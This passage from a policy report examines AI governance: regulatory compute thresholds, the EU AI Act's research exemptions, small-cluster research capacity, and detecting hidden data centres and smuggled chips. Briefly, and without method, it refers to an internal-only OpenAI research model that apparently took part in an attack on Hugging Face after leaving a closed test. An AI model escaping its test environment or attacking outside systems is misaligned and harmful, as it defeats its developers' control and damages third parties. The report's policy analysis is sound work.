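| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk | None | Commission able to enforce since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for the main duties | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to the other two states | Similar to the other two states | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

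Small laboratories are far below these lines. A university group with 16 H100s running at their rated speed would need about ten weeks to reach 10^23 FLOP, 20 years to reach 10^25 and 200 years to reach 10^26. Leaving such groups out is sensible if danger requires scale. If somebody found a way to build a dangerous model with little computation, none of the computation lines would apply. The Commission could still designate the model, but only if it knew the model existed.

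Revenue is an even weaker guide to danger. A start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors but sells nothing has no revenue, so it would escape the main duties under California and New York law however large its training runs were. Lawmakers use revenue to protect small businesses from paperwork. That is reasonable for a company adapting somebody else's model, but a company working directly on superintelligence may not want customers.

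Secret government projects also fall outside all four laws. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says that the AI Act exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops them. The American state laws apply to commercial developers, and states have no power to inspect classified federal programmes.

Yet the AI Act may cover some academics who pose little danger. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models or code alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, could be liable under it. Researchers who keep their work private avoid that risk. This is an odd result for a law about risk, since published work is the easiest for others to check.

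### The EU's research exemption

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* contains two exemptions for research. A scientific exemption covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A pre-release exemption covers research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. These exemptions make sense for a product that can harm people only after they start using it, but not for unreleased models like those in the OpenAI incident.

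Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, examined how far the exemptions reach before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The memo's argument for covering models used only inside a company has four steps:

1. A model that helps a company's staff, with tools and permissions attached, is part of an AI system.
2. The Act says that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the EU.
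3. The preamble says that when a developer builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as being on the market.
4. The pre-release exemption therefore ends when internal use begins, and the Act applies unless the scientific exemption does.

The second step is weak when applied to American companies, which could argue that a model running in California for Californian staff isn't in use in the EU. The third step depends on the preamble, which courts use to interpret a law but not to override it. The same passage excludes models used for purely internal processes if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo calls the question open.

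The scope of the scientific exemption is uncertain because the Act doesn't define scientific research. The Act contrasts such research with "product-oriented" research, and most work at an AI company is arguably aimed at a product. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. A similar rule for AI might exempt small experiments in a secure environment. A test that escaped onto the internet would be hard to exempt. But EU data protection law is broader and counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific.

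According to OpenAI's technical report, cited in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's staff were already using that model for other work, Pistillo's argument might bring it under the Act. If they were still only testing it, the pre-release exemption would seem to apply even on Pistillo's reading. Andrš warns companies not to assume that whatever they keep in-house is out of scope.

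One could also argue on other grounds that the Act applies. Under the code of practice, developers of covered models must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. The pre-release exemption also does not lift the rules on testing in real-world conditions, according to the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law. The models did end up in real-world conditions, but those rules seem to cover tests that a developer plans to run there, and OpenAI had planned a closed test.

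Legal opinion is divided. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act did require OpenAI to report its incident, but that similar incidents in future might not have to be reported.

### The Commission's inquiries

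The European Commission is now testing these arguments. In October, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, had sent the providers of the most advanced models requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

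Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. By 6 December the Commission had not announced any. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wants to know whether the attacks affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

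Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. If that view prevails, companies with models on the European market will have to treat their own test environments as a legal risk. Otherwise, the Act will barely cover the stage at which these models did their damage, and legislators would have to amend it. Either way, the Act would be hard to apply to a developer that offers nothing in Europe and does not release its models.

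## How much dangerous research can be done with few chips?

Laws and treaty drafts mostly don't restrict small clusters, because nobody can train a frontier model on a few chips. But inventing a better training method can take far less computation than training a frontier model with it. If researchers need only a handful of chips to find better methods, a small hidden group could keep making progress after the large data centres had stopped. If they need thousands, a limit on chips would prevent much of the research that a ban would target.

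### What past innovations cost

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, an American and a Chinese model whose developers published unusually full accounts of their training. Barnett excluded methods that the developers had not used in these models or their predecessors, even famous ones. For each innovation, Barnett read the paper that introduced it, added up the computation for all the models in the paper's experiments, and worked out how fast the hardware was.

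The transformer took very little compute to develop. Google's researchers used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. All the experiments in their paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and one H100 could repeat them in little more than a day.

Either a limit of eight H100s or a cap on total computation at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed about half of the innovations. Nine of the 36 used almost no computation, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a large cluster for a short time. For example, PTD-P, a method for splitting a training run across many chips, used the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

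The estimate of half is less certain than it sounds. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations, and 13 of those clearly needed less hardware than eight H100s. If all the other innovations needed more, the share would be just over a third. The innovations without figures include all five methods that DeepSeek developed itself.

Recent innovations also used much more computation. Eight of the 36 date from 2024, and five of those took over 10^23 FLOP, thousands of times as much as the transformer. Excluding innovations that used almost no computation, the amount used grew about 2.5 times a year. If this continued until 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, so a cap of eight H100s might block much more research in future than it would have in the past. But some of the growth probably happened because researchers tend to use whatever chips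 they have.

Barnett warns that the catalogue leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and everything closed companies kept to themselves. The failed experiments could have used a lot of computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would use them more carefully, stopping unpromising experiments early and looking for methods that suit small models.

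### Why the largest gains need scale

An idea can take few chips to invent but need a large cluster to be of much use. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in the efficiency of language-model training between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computation it needed to perform as well.

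Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The whole modern design was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for methods not tested in the experiments, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computation. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide computation between a bigger model and more data, gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, these two changes made up 88% of the improvement the researchers could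 account for.

Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 rests on a very long extrapolation. They ran no experiments on training data and tested no innovations from after 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had looked for this kind of dependence on scale in the historical record and found very little. Controlled experiments are better evidence here than a statistical fit to hundreds of models that differ in many ways. Cunningham and colleagues consider it settled that past progress favoured large scales.

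This is compatible with Barnett's findings because one study measures the computing power needed to develop an idea, and the other measures how valuable the idea is at different model sizes. The transformer's inventors, for example, needed less computing power than one modern chip provides, but most of the transformer's value appeared only when companies trained much larger models.

A small group might also fail to recognise a good idea. It would probably have noticed the transformer, since the modern version was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a few seconds. But it could easily have missed Chinchilla scaling, because the older rule works about as well at small sizes. Researchers had got that rule wrong partly because they had studied small models, and the experiments that corrected it took about 10^23 FLOP.

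Scher cites the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer on the opposite mistake of trusting one of the many ideas that work only in small experiments.

However, developers may have found so many methods that favour scale because they expected to keep getting more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody had much reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed, small amount of computation. A cap would give developers that reason. Gundlach and colleagues' results describe the research people chose to do, so they can't rule out a very good method for small clusters that nobody has looked for.

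### What sixteen chips can do

In real use, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or 40% of its rated speed. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave 16 H100s unmonitored, which together perform about 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second. At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP takes about five years.

Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and run at half their rated speed. The table gives both versions.

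| Work | Computation | 16 H100s, 16-bit at 40% of rated speed | 16 H100s, 8-bit at 50% of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in the transformer paper | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | Under 2 hours | 42 minutes |
| Run that needs no approval under the draft | Up to 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 days |
| Experiments behind Chinchilla scaling | About 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 11 weeks |
| Largest legal run under the draft | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |
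| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2,500 years | 1,000 years |

Sixteen chips are therefore nearly useless for training a frontier model from scratch. At the slower speed, a group that started a run of 10^24 FLOP today would finish in late 2031. The run would use a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024.

Sixteen chips are much more useful for research. In a year they could supply 2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for 200 experiments of 10^21 FLOP or 20 of 10^22. Two-thirds of the innovations that Barnett catalogued used less than 10^22 FLOP in their published experiments. Several of those needed a bigger cluster, but mostly to test ways of spreading work over many chips, which a group with 16 has little use for. So the cap on small clusters would slow research without stopping it.

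The group's models would improve as its methods did. For an 18-day run to match a run of 10^24 FLOP today, the group's methods would need to become 100 times as efficient. That would take about four years if algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher's team assumes. Cunningham and colleagues report that work by Gundlach's team implies an improvement of only 1.5 times a year at small scale, compared with 2.5 times at the frontier. At 1.5 times a year, the same gain would take over 11 years. These rates come from a period when thousands of researchers were publishing their results, and a small group working alone would presumably progress more slowly.

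The larger danger is that a good method reaches somebody with more chips. A description of it might fill a few pages. A state with 10,000 hidden H100s could use it in a 10^24 FLOP run lasting about three days. A group might also link several small sites, although connections between buildings are much slower than those inside a data centre. Linking sites this way would break the treaty, but inspectors would first have to find them.

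### Starting from an open model

A small group could download an open-weight model only months behind the best closed ones instead of training its own from scratch. Training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s 25 years. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold even a leading open model of about one terabyte.

It could then change that model with further training, known as post-training. The treaty draft limits post-training of older models to 10^23 FLOP. This restrains a company with a large cluster, but does little to restrain someone with 16 H100s, which would take about six months to reach the limit.

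How much a group could achieve below that limit is unclear. The best evidence on small clusters comes from Barnett, who studied only pretraining and so left out post-training, the research a small group would be most likely to do. Barnett notes that post-training has generally used much less computation, so experiments on it may need less too. That may be changing, because companies now spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Post-training can also bring large gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training models to reason at length before answering improved them as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have, although such models need more computation to run.

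How much a group can do with few chips also depends on its goal. A group trying to build a superintelligence would probably run out of computing power long before it succeeded, but one that wanted help with a single harmful task, such as breaking into computers, might need only a modest improvement to a model it already had. The more capable the open models that companies release before a treaty, the better the models hidden groups can start from afterward.

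### When AI does the research

With automated AI research, a hidden group would have little need to recruit experts who might talk, because it could run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. Scher expects a covert project to need only computing power once AI systems are good enough at research.

Research done by AI models will need more computing power than research done by people, because the models themselves run on chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one frontier developer has enough computing power for a workforce equal to at least millions of top researchers, assuming that expert-level models will need about as much computing power to run as today's models. For a company with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, this implies roughly one to a few researchers per chip.

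Sixteen chips might then run enough AI researchers to do the work of a few dozen people. That would greatly increase what a team of three could do, but it would leave no chips for experiments. If the group used half its chips for the AI researchers, an 18-day experiment would take 36 days. The AI researchers would also have to run on a fairly small model, because a terabyte model fills most of the memory of all 16 chips.

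A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could run tens of thousands of automated researchers, more than the total technical staff of the leading AI companies, without recruiting anyone. Automation therefore helps a secret state project much more than a small group with few chips, as long as the project has a capable enough model.

Adding researchers speeds up a project less than proportionally, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of automated research, in which doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. For example, if progress rose with the square root of effort, a project with 10,000 times as many researchers would be only 100 times as fast.

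### Does computation limit research?

More researchers don't help if they have no chips to test their ideas on. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how serious this limit is. Most of them ask whether AI research could speed itself up at a leading company with a fixed stock of chips, but the answer matters for hidden groups too.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets out the problem with a standard formula from economics:

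Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The speed of AI progress can be modelled as depending on computation and research labour, with a number ρ describing how easily labour can replace computation. If ρ is negative and computation stays at today's level, progress has a maximum speed however many researchers there are. Epoch AI argued for a limit of this kind using a figure from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, unlimited AI researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. At −0.2, the maximum would be 32 times today's speed.

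Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. Economists estimate ρ from small changes in the number of workers, so their estimates don't cover workers who become much cleverer or think much faster. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models each year. Progress didn't slow down, which suggests that those aren't the only experiments that count.

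Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so a compute shortage would matter only after a great deal of acceleration. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily computation can replace researchers. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that chips can replace researchers fairly easily. But the companies' models were also growing, so the cost of one experiment near the frontier rose faster than salaries. If progress depends on those experiments, the same spending suggests that researchers and computation can hardly replace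 each other.

The elasticity of substitution was 2.58 in the first version and about zero in the second. A value above 1 means that one input can readily replace the other. Both estimates come from 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research used a third as much computation as training at every company in every year. If that ratio changed much over time, both results could be wrong.

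Newer work hasn't settled the question. In their review, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They think limited computing power would prevent runaway progress if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they also think researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments.

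Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, to make research at least 15% more productive. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, a figure that is probably too high. It works out to 9% for each of the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since early 2025. The effect appears to be growing, but if a company with a vast number of chips had not reached the threshold, a group with 16 chips is very unlikely to.

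Davidson's formula is even more discouraging for such a group, because the maximum speed of progress falls in proportion to computation. Sixteen H100s have about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. With ρ at −0.2, the group would need over 3,000 years to make one year of OpenAI's progress, even with unlimited AI researchers. That can't be right, since eight old chips were enough to invent the transformer, and Davidson warns against extrapolating so far. A site with 10,000 H100s requires much less extrapolation. By the same calculation, it could reach almost a fifth of OpenAI's pace, which is fast enough to overtake a country that had stopped.

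## Can secret projects be found?

A site with 10,000 H100s is also about the smallest that anyone has publicly shown how to find from space. The figure comes from *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. It examines where enforcement of a treaty would fail first, and splits enforcement into three tasks for governments: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding undeclared chips.

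As a crude fallback, governments can cut power to a known data centre if inspectors can't tell what it is doing, and if new chips keep disappearing, they can halt production at the few factories able to make them. But they can't cut power to a site they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous work comes to need less equipment. The eight proposals they compare pay more attention to monitoring known sites than to finding hidden chips.

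The methods for finding hidden work differ in what they reveal and in whether the suspected state has to cooperate.

| Method | What it can reveal | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings and their cooling equipment | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | The same things in finer detail and from the side | The state that controls the airspace |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | The power company's, and in practice its government's |
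| Chip sales and customs records | Buyers, quantities and declared destinations | The chipmaker's or customs office's, unless the records are public |
| Intelligence gathering | Hiring, payments, messages and plans | Nobody's |
| Interviews | What researchers and officials know | The host state's |
| Short-notice inspections | What is inside a building | The host state's, which a treaty can secure in advance |

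### Satellite images and electricity

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment can reveal it. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and could fit into 2,000 square metres, about the size of a supermarket. Buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In an American survey that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres had one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

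| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, like a hospital's or hotel's | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on something the size of a 12-metre container | Very low |

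MIRI's limit of 16 H100s for undeclared clusters is far below anything in the table.

The limit of 10,000 rests on a single study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below 10. Those four drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the real limit could be well below 10. Four misses are also very little evidence, because a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a greater effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have methods they don't publish.

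Sites are harder to find when a state deliberately hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could exist undetected. This is a judgement, and they say the subject needs more study.

Unlike satellite images, electricity records show how a building's power use changes through the day. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's use hardly changes. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it couldn't tell from the load alone that the customer was training AI. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar loads, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, which average about 75 megawatts each. The larger difficulty is that a state with a secret project is unlikely to share its electricity records.

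Sensors that pick up sound or vibration from cooling equipment could help detect underground sites, which satellites can't show. But the sensors have to be close to the site, so they can only confirm a suspicion.

### The problem of false alarms

Even a good test produces many false alarms when inspectors use it to find a few sites among thousands of buildings. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country has 20,000 candidate buildings, five of which are hidden AI sites. A test flags all five, but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That is about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one in 200 flagged buildings is a hidden site. Inspectors who visited two buildings a day would need more than 16 months to check them all.

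The number of candidates is realistic for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, not counting the hospitals and cold stores that resemble them from outside. For sites above 10 megawatts, the estimate is only 335 to 1,325. With 1,000 candidates, the same test would raise about 50 false alarms, and inspectors could visit every one. Small sites are therefore harder to find, both because they look more ordinary and because many more buildings resemble them.

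Combining tests reduces false alarms. If a second test also had a 5% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 50 of the 1,000 false alarms would remain. Koopmanschap and Barten would combine satellite images with electricity records for this reason, but they treat the two as independent, which is probably too optimistic. A building that uses a lot of power around the clock also tends to need a lot of cooling, so both tests could flag a large cold store. A sales record or a tip from an informant would narrow the list more, because the operator of a cold store has no reason to buy AI chips.

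### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would control, and tracking them works equally well whether they go to one large site or many small ones. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Besides TSMC and ASML, these include SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. A few governments could therefore require every new chip to go to a monitored site.

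No public register of this kind exists. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates who owns the world's AI chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to others. Epoch AI says the other owners include small cloud companies, national AI projects, businesses and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster.

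It is possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Five American companies hold over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but they have data centres in many countries, and the explorer doesn't record which chips are where. A separate Epoch AI project had located data centres containing only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a government with access to company records should do much better. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

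Public information is worst for China. An earlier Epoch AI dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI computing power in early 2025, but only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Estimates of who owns the chips are also rough. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had added about a million H100-equivalents to the category for other owners. The error was as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of all unaccounted-for chips.

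Future chips could report their own location. A server would send the chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was less than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip sold to a Malaysian company hadn't gone to China, without learning which building it was in. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before anyone could trust the results. A device fitted next to an existing chip could do the same, but inspectors would have to find the chip first.

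### What smuggling reveals

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling since then is a test of how well governments can track chips, and the results so far are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

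Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It added up the chips missing from legitimate supply chains, according to indictments and news investigations, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undiscovered cases. It also estimated how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how many each sells. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The known cases come to nearly 300,000, so if the low end of the range is right, investigators and journalists have already uncovered most of the smuggling. Epoch AI's central guess is that only about a quarter comes to light. The true rate for chips is unknown, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

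Trade statistics give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A sixfold difference is hard to dismiss, although two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons. Tracing individual shipments is much harder. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted chips to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia (C4ADS 2026). They were worth $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the $3.2 billion difference between the Chinese and Malaysian figures.

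In the newest criminal case, from 8 December, the American Justice Department accused a Chinese electronics executive of diverting Nvidia servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that some of the alleged customers had ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors also say the group deceived American inspectors after the real servers had left for China. If so, the inspectors needed to confirm that the equipment was genuine as well as present.

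The charges extend an earlier case about Supermicro, an American server maker. In March, prosecutors accused its co-founder of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the charges didn't name the company, according to Fortune (2026). Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four cases between November 2025 and October 2026, with eleven people charged and about $974 million of diverted goods. The total is approximate because the cases measure value differently.

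The December charges may also mean that Epoch AI's total for known cases is too high. In April, it listed Supermicro at about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed at 111,000, and treated them as separate because they seemed to have different suppliers. Prosecutors now link the two. If both figures include some of the same servers, Epoch AI has counted those servers twice.

These cases also took a long time to become public. Prosecutors say $510 million of Supermicro's servers reached China in April and May 2025, but they did not announce charges until ten months later. Officials had suspicions earlier, since the Commerce Department had put some shipments on hold. Still, in ten months a site with 10,000 H100s could carry out about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

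None of this shows directly how a treaty would perform. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so Chinese officials have no reason to help the United States find them. If China joined a treaty, it would have to declare the chips, and many are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres. But inspectors would start with sales records that are wrong about several hundred thousand chips. They would also face a government that wanted to hide something, which can do far more than traders seeking a profit.

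### How much could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about finding existing chips. Its proposal for a US-China agreement, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), assumes that the two governments could locate 98.5% of them. Most are in enormous data centres, and the governments could trace the rest through the records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. Epoch AI linked only 78% of chips to an owner, but it had only public information, while governments could demand the companies' internal records.

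Even so, 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. If one state controlled all 300,000, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven weeks at realistic speeds. If the world's stock of chips grew tenfold before an agreement, 1.5% would be about 3 million.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This time estimate matters more than the figure of 98.5% for chips outside the project, and it is much harder to check, because it depends on how quickly algorithms improve and how many of the improvements reach the secret project. A discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of discovery.

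### Intelligence, interviews and inspections

Intelligence agencies can look for the people and money behind a project as well as its buildings. According to Scher, watching organisations and researchers already under suspicion is fairly straightforward, but finding a project that nobody suspects is much harder. An agency watching a suspect might intercept messages, notice payments for renting chips, or see that several experts have changed jobs at once. Data centres and chips are the only conspicuous things AI research needs, and it may not need many of them, so Scher expects AI projects to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes.

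States already accept some of this monitoring. Since SALT I, the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, arms control treaties have let each side watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and have banned interference with them. An AI treaty could include the same clause. Agencies can also read what researchers publish, as nuclear inspectors do. Reading publications would catch people who openly oppose the ban, but probably not a military project.

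Interviews could reveal work that leaves no trace outside a building. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but someone who works on a secret government project is unlikely to talk about it in front of an official. Lie detectors wouldn't solve this. The CIA requires all its staff to take such tests, but scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening. Interviews will also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Some insiders may come forward without being interviewed, and an AI treaty would have to protect them.

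Short-notice inspections are the most direct check. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. MIRI's draft is much weaker, because the United States and China would both have to approve an inspection. But no country has ever demanded such an inspection under the convention, perhaps because the threat of one deters cheating so well that nobody needs to, or perhaps because governments are unwilling to make such a serious accusation. Nobody knows, therefore, whether a major power would open a secret military site at a few days' notice.

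Scher also proposes international search warrants, approved by a judge appointed with the host country's agreement. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so searching their files could uncover banned work even if the chips were gone.

Inspectors and judges need a specific address, though, which makes false alarms a political problem. If only one suspicious building in 200 is a hidden AI site, nearly every inspection will intrude on an innocent factory, hospital or army base. A government would probably tolerate a few such inspections, but after several dozen it might reasonably suspect the other side of using them to spy.

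### Known data centres

Two reports from 2025 are much more hopeful about verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states couldn't verify detailed rules for data centres today, but probably could within a few years if they worked seriously on it. In one of their schemes, states would fit purpose-built monitoring devices in their data centres. They would also set up a shared facility, checked by both sides, where computers could test a state's compliance without revealing its secrets.

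Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem difficult by assuming that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty still has to cover. Their conclusion therefore doesn't depend on favourable technology or unusually open governments.

The other report, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Its methods include measuring a data centre's power use and network traffic, and rerunning parts of the centre's declared work to see whether the results match. With such checks, the operator can account for how the chips were used. The operator keeps a log of the chips' work, inspectors test samples from it, and the operator tries to show that the unexplained hours are too few for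 a banned training run.

This standard is hard to meet. At realistic speeds, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 7.3 million chip-hours a month, so it would have to account for over 90% of them to rule out a banned run in that month. To rule out a run spread over a year, it would have to account for over 99%. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of checking to be difficult and consider it more promising to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. It could still run models that answer users' questions, but it couldn't efficiently join other groups in a large training run.

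These hopeful findings are about data centres that a state has already opened to inspectors, so they don't conflict with Koopmanschap and Barten's. Koopmanschap and Barten also think governments can control such data centres, if necessary by switching them off. But a monitoring device can't reveal a building where nobody has installed one. Harack and colleagues themselves say that states can't reliably learn the details of each other's computing without cooperation.

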